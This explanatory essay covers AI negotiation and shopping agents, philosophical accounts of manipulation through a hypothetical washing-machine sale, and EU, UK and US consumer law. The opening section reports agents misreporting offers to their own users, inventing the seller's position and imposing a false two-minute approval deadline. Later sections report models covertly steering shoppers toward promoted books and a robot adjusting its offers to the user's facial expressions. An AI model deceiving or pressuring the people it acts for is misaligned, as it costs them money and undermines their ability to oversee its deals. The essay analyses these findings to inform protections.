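*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, the other paper of October 2026, suggests that the protection a user gets from having to approve every deal depends on what the agent tells them. The researchers ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games, including the sale of a car and the division of camping supplies. In half of the negotiations, the agent had only a description of what its user wanted. In the other half, it could privately consult a simulated user, who had to consent before a deal became final.

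Parties with a user present earned 13.7 per cent more on average. Their agents made five offers per negotiation instead of about three, and conceded in smaller steps. The gain came from what the user said. It disappeared when the user answered every question with "I'll leave it to you", and was 7 per cent when the user spoke properly at the start but was passive afterwards. There was no significant gain in the two games in which players trade several kinds of items, so users seem to have helped their agents more with holding out for a better price than with finding good trades.

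In 14.3 per cent of the negotiations, however, the agent misled or pressured its own user. Most often it misreported the talks. In one case, an agent told its user the counterpart was offering $52 when the real offer was $48. If the user is a seller whose minimum is $50, they will approve the deal and lose $2 while believing they have gained. In another case, the agent urged its user to accept by claiming the seller wouldn't lower the price, though the seller had never said so.

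The rate of misreporting ranged from 1.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Another GPT-5.6 model judged the reports, so the ranking of companies calls for some caution. Misleading the user had almost no relation to how much the agent earned, so a user can't infer from good results that an agent's reports are honest.

The users in this experiment couldn't see the conversation between the two agents. As a simple improvement, the approval screen could copy the price and terms directly from the counterpart's offer and show the agent's opinion separately. It should also show what the user would have without the deal. To make a decision, a buyer needs information like "$34,000, and another dealer asks $30,000" rather than "great news, we're within budget," which mostly encourages them to agree.

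Even an honest request loses its value if the user stops reading. The calculation for the holiday flat assumed that the user always recognises a bad deal. If a tired user catches only half of them, asking is worth 14 − 6 − 3 = 5 instead of 11. If the user catches one in four, asking is worth 2, the same as accepting without asking, and a user who approves everything would be better off if the agent didn't ask. None of these experiments measured how real people respond after many requests, so we don't know when fatigue sets in. But requests that no longer benefit the user can still benefit the deployer, who can say that the user approved the deal.

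An agent can reduce the burden on the user by asking about preferences that will come up again. If it asks "Do you mind stairs?" instead of "Do you want this flat?", it can use the answer for every later flat without a lift. The user could also let the agent make small, refundable purchases without asking. Approval requests would then be rare enough to stand out.

Deadlines weaken approval even when requests are rare. In the user-presence experiment, one agent announced that it would finalise the deal unless its user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. A user who is driving or asleep would then count as having agreed. An agent may also unknowingly pass on false urgency from the other side. One tactic in Liu's test is an offer that supposedly expires soon but in fact keeps improving.

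Users can cause trouble by setting deadlines for their agents. When Wang and colleagues gave agents transaction targets and deadlines, the agents committed to 1,921 deals, up from 1,457, and every model tried more often to promise one item to several buyers. A user who tells an agent to sell a sofa by Friday may find that two people think they have bought it.

If the user doesn't answer in time, the agent should treat the answer as no, unless the user has said otherwise for that kind of deal. This will sometimes lose a good offer. When the flat is 98 per cent likely to suit the user, letting it go leaves them 18.8 worse off on average. The agent can often avoid that loss by telling the counterpart that it needs approval and asking them to hold the offer. Heyneman's agent could have told the businessman in Switzerland that it would have an answer about the sponsorship in the morning.

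## Sales conversations and manipulation

Many shoppers will face a seller's agent without an agent of their own. They can always refuse, but the seller's agent may influence whether they do, and philosophers disagree about when such influence becomes manipulation. A hypothetical sale illustrates the disagreement.

Ruth's washing machine has broken, and one evening she asks a shop's agent about a model that costs $600. The agent recommends one at $700 instead. It tells her, correctly, that the more expensive machine will save her about $40 a year in electricity. When she asks about spin speeds, it says that few customers understand washing machines as well as she does, which it tells everyone. It also says that the price goes up at midnight, which is false. By eleven o'clock she is answering in a word or two, and she has mentioned that she got up at five. The agent has waited until now to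 bring up a five-year warranty for $120, because the shop has found that tired customers say yes more often. It describes the warranty accurately and offers to complete the purchase in one click if she adds it.

### Influence that bypasses reason

One common view is that manipulation bypasses a person's capacity to reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) explains that this definition is very narrow. It would exclude nagging, guilt trips and emotional blackmail, because their targets can still think about what they are doing.

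None of the agent's messages to Ruth would count as manipulation under this definition either. The false deadline even depends on Ruth reasoning well, since buying tonight is sensible if the price goes up at midnight. Because the definition doesn't cover an invented deadline, it is not much use to a designer.

### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a different account in *Manipulative Actions* (1996). According to Noggle, manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions go wrong. A belief can go wrong by being false, for example, and a fear by being out of proportion to the danger.

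The false deadline clearly counts as manipulation. The compliment counts if it is meant to make Ruth trust her own judgement more than she should, so that she stops comparing machines. The warranty is harder to classify because the agent says nothing false about it. It counts if the shop thinks the warranty isn't worth $120 and relies on Ruth's wish to go to bed to make her want it anyway.

The shop's beliefs matter because Noggle judges an attempt to influence someone by the influencer's own standards. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes his account as influencer-centred. On this account, a salesman who sincerely believed that every household needs the warranty would not be manipulating Ruth, however tired she was. This is a reasonable way to judge a person, since we usually blame people for what they mean to do.

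Noggle's account is less helpful with software. If the shop trained its agent only to maximise sales, the agent could have learned to wait until eleven without anyone forming a view about what Ruth ought to want. To apply the account, one would first have to decide whether the relevant standards are the developer's, the shop's or the model's. *Interpersonal Manipulation* says the account explains many standard cases and avoids counterexamples that defeated its rivals, but rejects it.

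### Hidden exploitation of weaknesses

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses as a decision-maker. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it. The paper treats deception as a special case of manipulation, so the false deadline counts as manipulation.

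The warranty offer also counts as manipulation, because Ruth knows that she is tired but doesn't know that the agent was waiting for her to get tired. Susser and colleagues worry about data collection because it can expose a person's particular weaknesses. They cite a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this ability to target advertisements.

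If Ruth recognises the compliment as sales patter, she can discount it, and the agent has only attempted to manipulate her. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry objects that some manipulation is impossible to miss. Suppose the agent asks about the warranty nine times and Ruth gives in to make it stop. The agent has hidden nothing from her, yet most people would call this manipulative. Philosophers who define manipulation as pressure short of coercion can explain why.

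| What the agent did | Bypasses reason | Makes an attitude go wrong | Secretly exploits a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a real saving | No | No | No |
| Praised Ruth's knowledge | No | If the praise is insincere | If she doesn't see through it |
| Invented a deadline | No | Yes | Yes |
| Waited until she was tired | Not entirely | If the shop thinks the warranty is a bad buy | Yes |

Even the first row depends on what the agent left out. If it knew that the $700 machine breaks down more often, mentioning only the electricity would mislead her with a true statement.

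The encyclopedia also quotes the philosopher Alan Strudler, whose idea is easier to apply. He says an influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it works. So a designer can ask how Ruth would respond if she knew how each influence worked. The $40 saving would be just as good a reason to buy the more expensive machine. The deadline would have no effect, and the compliment would have little. If the agent admitted that it had waited until she was tired, she would probably leave the warranty until tomorrow. Nagging passes this test because it works even on people who fully understand it, so an agent also needs a rule against asking again after a clear refusal.

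### Raising money for charity

How much this matters depends on how persuasive the agents are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving 2,888 people recruited online a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a text conversation. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, others talked to one of 18 professional canvassers, and a control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity, and the researchers paid them £140 an hour. The researchers did not tell people whether their partner was human.

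Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. Claude persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave larger amounts.

The researchers had told Claude to explain what donations achieve in practice. If its facts were accurate, this would not count as manipulation under any of the three accounts, so the experiment measures how persuasive Claude was, not whether it manipulated anyone. A donation also differs from a purchase because the donor expects nothing in return. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople or negotiators might do better than the people they tested. About four and a half months later, they offered the same participants a new £1 bonus and could no longer detect an effect.

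Their earlier experiments, on political opinions, suggest that the advantage comes from how fast and how much the models write. The models wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for champion debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, they made only about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against them.

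People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. A shopper who hears 37 claims about washing machines may therefore feel well informed but believe several that are false.

### Steering people towards a book

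*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether a shopping assistant could steer people without their noticing. The researchers asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They had randomly picked a fifth of the books to promote. Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked the promoted books higher. The rest chatted with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

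Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column of the table gives the average share of the books they named that were in fact promoted. Participants who had noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted books | Chose a promoted book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
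| Chat that listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would have produced about 20 per cent, so chatting with a model alone made little difference. Instructing the model to persuade had a large effect, and the five models did not differ significantly. Only 22.3 per cent of the people whom the model openly tried to persuade reported any bias.

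The models rarely invented facts. They wrote 67 more words about a promoted book than about the others and often attached warnings to the rest. When people chose a promoted book, the models had tended to add more caveats about the alternatives or describe them more flatly. This is only a correlation, because each model varied its tactics with the conversation, but it suggests that a seller can steer people mainly by making the alternatives sound dull.

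Salvi and colleagues tested whether people valued the book they had chosen by offering them $1 for it. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers conclude that the models had created real conviction. But most participants preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so few of them can have wanted their book very much. People making a larger purchase, such as a washing machine, have more reason to resist a sales pitch.

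The design also limited how much harm the steering could do. The assistant searched for five books that matched the person's request, and the computer chose one at random to promote. People steered toward that book therefore still got something close to what they had asked for. A real shop might promote the product with the highest profit margin, which could suit the customer much less.

The researchers then told everyone which books they had promoted and let them reconsider. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups that had faced persuasion, compared with 1 point in the search group. If 35 in 100 had kept the book at first, about one in seven changed their minds. On Strudler's idea, this suggests that ignorance of the promotion explains only a few of the decisions to keep the book. However, people could choose only between the book and the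 dollar, so some may have kept the promoted book while wishing they had picked another.

### A robot that reads faces

Ruth's agent guessed from her short answers that she was tired. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses a camera to estimate from a person's face how pleasant and how intense their feelings are. Sixty-six students at a Turkish university negotiated with the agent, a small humanoid robot, over a shared holiday, including where to go and where to stay.

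Each student negotiated twice. In one session the robot used a standard model for reading faces. In the other it used a model that had adapted to that student during a six-minute practice negotiation and continued to adapt.

The robot sets a target for how much its next offer should be worth to itself, on a scale from 0 to 1. As the deadline approaches, the target depends increasingly on the time left. Earlier, it depends mostly on

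*U* + *a*²*E* − (1 − *a*²)*m*Δ

where *U* is the value of the robot's last offer, *E* is the change in the person's expression (from −1 to 1), and *a* measures how much the person's bidding has responded to the robot's. Δ is the recent improvement in the person's offers, and *m* determines how strongly the robot returns the favour. Suppose the person's offers haven't changed and *a* is 0.5. If *E* is 0.2, the robot asks for 0.05 more than last time, and if *E* is −0.2, it asks for 0.05 less. It therefore holds out when people seem pleased and gives way when they don't.

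*E* is positive whenever the changes in pleasantness and intensity add up to more than zero. Someone who is getting angry may show a small fall in pleasantness and a large rise in intensity, which makes *E* positive, so the robot could stand firm because the person is upset.

The adapted model raised the robot's average result from 0.73 to 0.75. Concessions rose from 28.1 to 37.4 per cent of the students' moves, but the students' results hardly changed, at 0.75 compared with 0.76. In a negotiation over several issues, the robot can gain without the other side losing. Both versions read faces, so the gain shows the value of adapting to a particular person, not of reading faces. In the first sessions alone, the differences were smaller and could be due to chance.

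Keskin and colleagues warn that a fully self-interested version of their agent could exploit mental fatigue or frustration by making aggressive offers when a person is vulnerable. Under the present rule, the robot makes a slightly better offer to a student whose energy fades without any change in pleasantness. Reversing the sign of *E* would be enough to make it press harder instead.

### Guessing the most a buyer will pay

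A seller's agent can also use personal information to set the price. Suppose the shop lets its agent choose a price for the better washing machine and make each customer one final offer. The shop's reservation value is $500. The customers' reservation values are spread evenly between $500 and $700, and Ruth would pay up to $700 because she has a baby and no other shop can deliver this week.

If the agent knows only the spread, a price of *p* sells to a share (700 − *p*)/200 of customers and earns the shop *p* − 500 from each. The average gain per customer is

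(*p* − 500)(700 − *p*)/200

which is largest at $600. Ruth pays $600 and keeps half of the $200 surplus.

Now suppose the agent learns about the baby and finds from past orders that Ruth pays extra for fast delivery. It estimates that her limit is between $680 and $700 and quotes $680, so the shop gets $180 of the surplus and she gets $20. Another customer, Omar, would pay at most $560. He would not buy the machine at $600, but an agent that estimates his limit equally well offers it to him for $540.

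| Customer | Gains at $600: customer, shop | Gains with personal data: customer, shop |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth (limit $700) | $100, $100 | $20, $180 |
| Omar (limit $560) | $0, $0 | $20, $40 |
| Average of all customers | $25, $50 | about $9, about $90 |

The personal data raises the total gain from $75 to nearly $100 per customer because the shop no longer turns away people like Omar. But customers as a group end up with much less, which makes the division of the gain less fair.

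In the budget experiment by Zhu and colleagues, buyers' agents revealed the same kind of information when a seller asked. In Ruth's case the agent doesn't need to ask, and she may never learn why her price was $680. But she can compare that price with her alternatives, so this probably isn't manipulation. It is closer to the unfair advantage Wertheimer described, since shops competing to deliver this week would have offered her a lower price. Requiring sellers to show everyone the same price would protect Ruth but exclude Omar.

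### Disclosure and bans on particular tactics

Disclosure is the obvious remedy for hidden promotion. In the book experiment, a warning and labels doubled participants' scores for identifying promoted books, but the fall in purchases from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent was not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that labels are useless, because with about 400 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. The two groups also took part in different weeks, which weakens the comparison.

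Salvi and colleagues suggest that the labels revealed which books were sponsored but not what the model was doing to sell them. Occasionally the models presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. A better notice might read "This assistant has instructions to recommend this book and has told you less about the others," but the researchers did not test anything so specific. Disclosing that a machine wrote the message may help even less. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

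Banning particular tactics is easiest when somebody can check the facts. A shop's price records would show that Ruth's deadline was false. But a ban on lying would have changed little in the book experiment, because the models steered people mostly by emphasis.

The models that had to avoid being noticed offer some evidence that restricting tactics can work. They personalised their appeals less and described the other books less flatly. They sold a promoted book to 40.7 per cent of people, compared with 61.2 per cent for models without that constraint. In the researchers' analysis, the change in tactics accounts for 57 per cent of the difference. The constrained models still sold far more promoted books than the search page did.

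The most effective change was to remove the goal of persuading people. A chat that merely listed promoted books first sold them to 26.8 per cent of participants, 34 percentage points less than the chat that tried to persuade. A shop could therefore keep a helpful assistant and still advertise beside the conversation, where customers can recognise an advertisement. Few shops are likely to do this voluntarily, because they would lose sales.

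### Emotional data and time to think

Keskin and colleagues say that users should consent before an agent reads their faces and should know that it adapts its strategy to what it sees. Their experiment can't show how much a ban on reading faces would protect people, because it had no version of the robot that ignored faces. A rule about cameras wouldn't cover written conversations, which can also reveal emotion. *Towards Emotion-Aware Agents For Negotiation Dialogues* measured emotion in 1,030 text negotiations by counting emoticons and emotional words and by running each message through a language model. Nearly 60 per cent of the messages contained at least one emotional word.

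Limiting how an agent may use a person's mood seems more promising than trying to stop it from detecting the mood. An agent that can tell Ruth is tired could offer to save her basket until tomorrow, and the shop could forbid it to introduce anything new after that. PRISMA, which detects emotions in text, would need a similar rule.

Ruth would also benefit from a cooling-off period. By the next morning she would have slept and seen that the price hadn't gone up. None of these experiments tested a delay of a day or two, but they give some idea of what one might do. In the opinion experiments, the models' effect shrank from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. But most people who had kept a promoted book still kept it after learning about the promotion. A delay may not help buyers much unless they also get new information or look at the alternatives.

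Another option, with more direct evidence behind it, is to limit the agent to human speed and message length. These limits made the models 4.2 points less persuasive about politics. The effect on purchases may not be the same, and long answers can help a shopper who wants detail, but a shop could easily test the limits.

### What an audit can find

In the book experiment, researchers compared how a model described promoted and unpromoted books, which revealed steering that most shoppers missed. The model described both in much the same way unless it was instructed to persuade. With those instructions, the difference was large, and part of it remained even when the model was trying to hide its intent. An auditor with the transcripts and a list of promoted products could therefore detect this kind of steering. The experiment doesn't address whether the risk of an audit would make shops behave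 better.

Some tactics would be hard to find in a single transcript. Ruth's transcript shows a truthful warranty offer at eleven o'clock. An auditor would have to compare thousands of conversations or see the agent's instructions to discover that the agent makes this offer when customers' answers get shorter.

An agent can also steer people by choosing which questions to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) explores this possibility in a simulation without human shoppers. If the agent asks Ruth about noise and energy use but never about her budget, the $700 machine may seem like the best choice even though everything the agent says is true. Auditors should therefore check which questions an agent leaves out.

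### When persuasion helps the buyer

A shop might reply that all selling influences people and that critics exaggerate this influence. Philosophers have had the same debate about advertising for decades. Roger Crisp and Tom Beauchamp held that advertising can be manipulative when it works by something other than information. Robert Arrington argued that it very seldom manipulates people, and Michael Phillips collected evidence that critics greatly overestimate its power. But Phillips's evidence dates from 1997 and concerns advertisements that couldn't answer questions or adapt to one customer. In the book experiment, a conversation that could do both had a large effect.

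An agent can't avoid influencing people. It has to mention one machine first, just as a doctor has to describe an operation by either its survival rate or its death rate. But this doesn't excuse every deliberate influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry draws an analogy with a passenger on a crowded train, who can't help bumping into people but has no right to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

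The shop's stronger argument in reply is that persuasion can be good for the buyer. The more expensive machine costs $100 more, but if it lasts ten years, it will save Ruth about $400 in electricity. An agent that persuades her to buy it helps her, and a more persuasive agent would help more people in the same way.

This defends the argument about electricity, which works because the saving is real. If the machine saved nothing, an honest agent could not make that argument. The false deadline and the late offer would sell a bad machine or a worthless warranty just as easily. The models in the book experiment were very successful at promoting books the computer had picked at random, so their success was no evidence that those books were better for the people who chose them.

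Suppose, though, that the false deadline makes Ruth buy the machine that is best for her. Susser and colleagues allow that a large enough benefit can sometimes justify manipulation, as a doctor might argue in an emergency. But Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that it takes empirical tests to show that manipulative technology deprives people of their autonomy. If they are right, a false deadline that leads Ruth to the right machine might seem to do no harm.

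The shop still has a poor excuse, because it profits from the sale and could have made a true argument. The same goes for the warranty. If it is worth $120 to Ruth, the agent could have described it at nine o'clock, while she was still asking questions.

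## What consumer law requires of negotiation agents

A shop whose agent invented Ruth's midnight deadline would probably already be breaking the law in Britain, the EU and the United States. Legislators wrote most of the relevant rules for human sellers, and regulators now apply them to software. They give fairly good protection to people who buy from companies, but much less to anyone else.

### A company answers for its agent

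The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published its guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* in March 2026. Under the guidance, a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. A business that breaks the law can be fined up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate its customers.

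The agent must give accurate information about prices, products and customers' rights. It must not mislead customers by what it says or leaves out, and it must respect their statutory rights, such as the right to return faulty goods. The CMA expects businesses to test an agent before using it, have a person check its work regularly, and correct problems quickly.

A Canadian tribunal had already applied the same principle in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages.

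Most of the guidance concerns agents that a company uses to deal with its customers, but one example comes close to a buyer's agent. It describes a comparison service that asks people what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The CMA says the service should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and what links it has with suppliers. A company that supplies a bargaining agent to shoppers would presumably owe them the same information, because they are its customers.

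### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. A breach can cost up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if a case meets every one of these conditions:

- **Technique:** the system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
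- **Distortion:** the aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- **Decision:** they therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- **Harm:** this causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The false deadline is a deceptive technique, and it may well get Ruth to buy tonight when she would otherwise have compared prices. But her loss is perhaps a hundred dollars, which is unlikely to count as significant harm. The Act's preamble includes harm to financial interests, so an agent that tricked someone out of their savings could fall under the ban. Harm to a group also counts, and a shop that deceived thousands of people might cause enough harm to qualify, though the Act gives no method for adding up small losses.

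The second condition covers effects as well as aims, so a shop can't escape the ban just by showing that nobody meant to distort anyone's choices. This would matter if an agent learned by itself to wait until customers were tired. But the shop could still dispute whether the word "purposefully" in the first condition applies, since it may be unclear whether anyone chose the tactic.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm. Being tired late at night is unlikely to count as a social or economic situation.

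The Act is stricter in workplaces and schools, where it bans systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer therefore couldn't use a camera like the one on the Turkish researchers' robot to decide how firmly to bargain with an employee over pay. PRISMA detects emotions in written messages, which are not biometric data, so the ban doesn't cover it even though its sample negotiation is about a job.

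### Telling people that they are dealing with software

Since August 2026 the AI Act has also required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with AI. This must happen by the start of the first interaction, unless it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Under the British guidance, which leaves more to the company's judgement, a business should tell customers they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions.

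The European rule stops a company from passing its agent off as a human in order to bluff more freely. However, the duty protects only people, so the Act doesn't require a buyer's agent and a seller's agent to identify themselves to each other.

American law is less uniform. California forbids anyone from using a bot to encourage a sale if they intend to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of its messages. A company that merely doesn't disclose that it is using a bot may not be violating this law.

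### Unfair sales practices

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, is consumers' main everyday protection against manipulation. It covers any trader that deals with consumers, whether a person or a program wrote the message. It prohibits practices that mislead consumers through false statements, true statements that deceive, or the omission of important information. It also prohibits aggressive practices, which include harassment, coercion and undue influence. In each case, the practice must be likely to make the average consumer take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken, but proof of significant harm is not required.

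A blacklist names practices that are unfair in all circumstances. One is falsely claiming that a product or its terms will be available for only a very limited time, in order to get an immediate decision. Here is how Ruth's conversation would fare if the shop were selling in the EU:

| What the agent did | AI Act | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Invented a deadline | Deceptive, but probably too little harm | On the blacklist |
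| Praised Ruth's knowledge insincerely | Probably too little harm | Probably lawful by itself |
| Waited until she was tired to offer the warranty | Probably too little harm | Unclear |
| Asked about the warranty nine times | Probably too little harm | Possibly aggressive |

It is unclear whether the late offer counts as undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power to put pressure on someone. An authority has to consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the person's judgement. A court might find that ordinary tiredness isn't grave enough. The shop's knowledge of when each customer gives in could count as a position of power, but an authority would need the shop's records to prove that the shop used this knowledge.

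In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, and Ruth's deadline would be a clear example. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Since 1980, its policy has been that a small harm to many people can be substantial, which could apply to software that takes a few dollars from each of a million customers.

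Neither the EU nor the United States generally bans personalised prices such as the $680 that the shop's agent worked out for Ruth. In the EU the shop would have to tell her that it had personalised the price through automated decision-making. New York has required a similar notice since November 2025. Neither notice would reveal that another customer was offered $540.

### Fourteen days to change one's mind

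EU consumers who buy at a distance from a trader can usually cancel within 14 days without giving a reason, and a contract can't take this right away. For purchases of goods, the period starts when the goods arrive. If the trader doesn't tell the consumer about the right, the period can run for up to a year longer.

Since 19 June 2026, traders that sell through an online interface have had to provide an online withdrawal function. It must be easy to find, be labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, and stay available throughout the withdrawal period. The consumer identifies the contract and then confirms the withdrawal with a second button. The trader must promptly send an acknowledgement that records the date and time.

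This cooling-off period would have let Ruth reconsider in the morning. It also helps someone whose agent made a deal while they slept, because they can cancel without proving that the agent went against their instructions. It doesn't cover some purchases, including goods made to the buyer's specifications.

American federal law has no equivalent for ordinary online purchases. The Federal Trade Commission's three-day cooling-off rule covers certain sales at people's homes and at temporary locations, but not sales made entirely online. An American buyer usually depends on the shop's returns policy.

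### When two programs make a contract

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every American state except New York has adopted, allows automated systems to form contracts. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts or responds without a person's review. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person.

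Section 10 lets people undo some mistakes. Suppose a customer who wants one sofa types "11" while dealing with a shop's agent, and the agent gives no chance to prevent or correct the error. The customer can cancel the order if they promptly tell the shop about the mistake, follow its reasonable instructions for returning anything received, and haven't used or benefited from the goods. The shop can't remove this right through its terms.

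The section covers errors that an individual makes when dealing with somebody else's agent. The drafters evidently had in mind a person facing a company's machine. If the customer's own agent mistakenly orders 11 sofas, no individual has made the error, so the customer has to rely on the general law of mistake, which is usually less generous.

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide how the law of mistake applies to trades made by software. After a fault on a currency exchange, trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades and argued that nobody could have meant to trade at such prices. Programs have no beliefs, so the court asked what the programmer who set the extreme price had known. The majority found that he had not known that anyone would trade at that price by mistake, and the exchange lost.

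UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, offered countries a different test in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. The model law recognises contracts made by automated systems and, unless the parties agree otherwise, attributes a system's actions to the person who uses it to make contracts. But the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it.

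If a buyer's agent agrees to pay €4,800 for a sofa listed at €480, the seller should realise that the buyer never expected this, and so couldn't hold the buyer to the deal. If the agent pays €510 when the buyer's secret limit is €500, the seller has no reason to suspect anything, and the buyer remains bound. The rule therefore protects people from absurd deals but not from slightly bad ones. It comes from a model law, which has no force until a country enacts it.

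### One sofa, two sellers

Marta lives in the EU and tells her agent to buy a sofa for up to €500. Her agent and a furniture shop's agent agree on €480, plus €30 for delivery.

Whether Marta and the shop have a contract depends on the country's law, but courts will normally treat each program's messages as those of the person or company using it. The shop is then bound even if its agent should have held out for €520. Marta may be in a better position, because under EU law an online buyer isn't bound unless the shop makes sure that the buyer explicitly acknowledges the obligation to pay, usually by pressing a clearly worded button. That rule dates from 2011 and doesn't settle whether a program's click counts as Marta's acknowledgement.

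She can in any case cancel within 14 days of delivery and get back €510, but she will usually have to pay for the return, which might cost €60 for a sofa. If she finds the same sofa for €440 with the same delivery charge, switching would save her €40 but cost her €60 in return shipping, so she would do better to keep the first one. The right to cancel therefore protects her more against choosing the wrong sofa than against paying slightly too much.

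An agent that bargains well could also entirely remove Marta's right to withdraw. Suppose it finds a trade that benefits both sides, in which the shop builds the sofa to fit her wall and she accepts a later delivery date. A sofa made to her measurements falls under the exception for custom goods, so she can't withdraw. The agent should consider this loss before it accepts the trade, and Marta would be wise to make it ask her first.

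Now suppose her agent buys the same sofa for €480 from the agent of Jonas, who is moving house. Jonas isn't a trader, so she loses most of her protection.

| | Furniture shop | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The shop, and normally Marta | Normally both |
| Cancelling without a reason | Marta only, within 14 days of delivery | Neither, unless they agreed to it |
| False urgency | Unfair practices rules and contract law | Contract law only |
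| Hidden defects | Shop liable if they appear within two years | Depends on national law and what Jonas promised |

If Jonas's agent lied about a crack in the frame, Marta could probably still undo the sale under national rules on fraud. But she would have to prove the lie, and no consumer authority would pursue him for it. The company that supplied his agent is still subject to the AI Act, whose ban on manipulation again applies only where there is significant harm.

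Online marketplaces in the EU must tell consumers whether a seller claims to be a trader and warn them if consumer rights don't apply. This warning is of little use if it reaches only Marta's agent. At the same price, the shop's sofa is worth more to her than Jonas's because she can return it, and an agent that compares only prices won't account for that.

If Marta had set a limit of €450 instead of €500, she could cancel the shop's sofa without giving a reason. With Jonas, she would probably have to pay €480 and then try to recover the extra €30 from the agent's supplier. Sebastian Heyneman, whose agent promised a Davos sponsorship, would have been in a similar position under EU law, because a consumer is someone who acts outside their business and he was promoting a startup.

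### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed rules for buying agents on 11 November 2026 in its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It keeps the bans on misleading and aggressive practices and adds new ones. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it, and their version would apply 12 months after entering into force. In Legal 500's *Inside The EU's Planned Digital Fairness Act* (2026), one law firm forecast that the act would not be in force before the end of 2028.

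Article 26 covers any trader that offers consumers software able to make contracts for them. According to *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the Irish law firm William Fry, consumers would have to choose at first use whether to confirm every contract, only some kinds, such as those above a certain price, or none. They could change this choice at any time. Before the consumer confirms a contract, the agent would have to show the key facts about the deal.

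If the agent's supplier receives payment for proposing a contract, or has any other conflict of interest with the seller, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer has chosen to let it act fully autonomously.

Suppose the furniture shop pays a 5 per cent commission, or €24, to the company behind Marta's agent, while another shop sells the same sofa for €440 and pays no commission. If Marta buys from the first shop on the agent's recommendation, the company gains €24 and she pays €40 more. Article 26 would at least require the agent to stop and tell her about the commission. Also showing her the €440 offer on the screen would be more useful to her.

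The law firm Bristows, cited in CIOtrends' Czech report *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, asks whether a commission paid only after a completed sale counts as a payment "for proposing" a contract. If it doesn't, suppliers could avoid part of the rule by changing when they get paid, although the wording about conflicts of interest might still apply to them.

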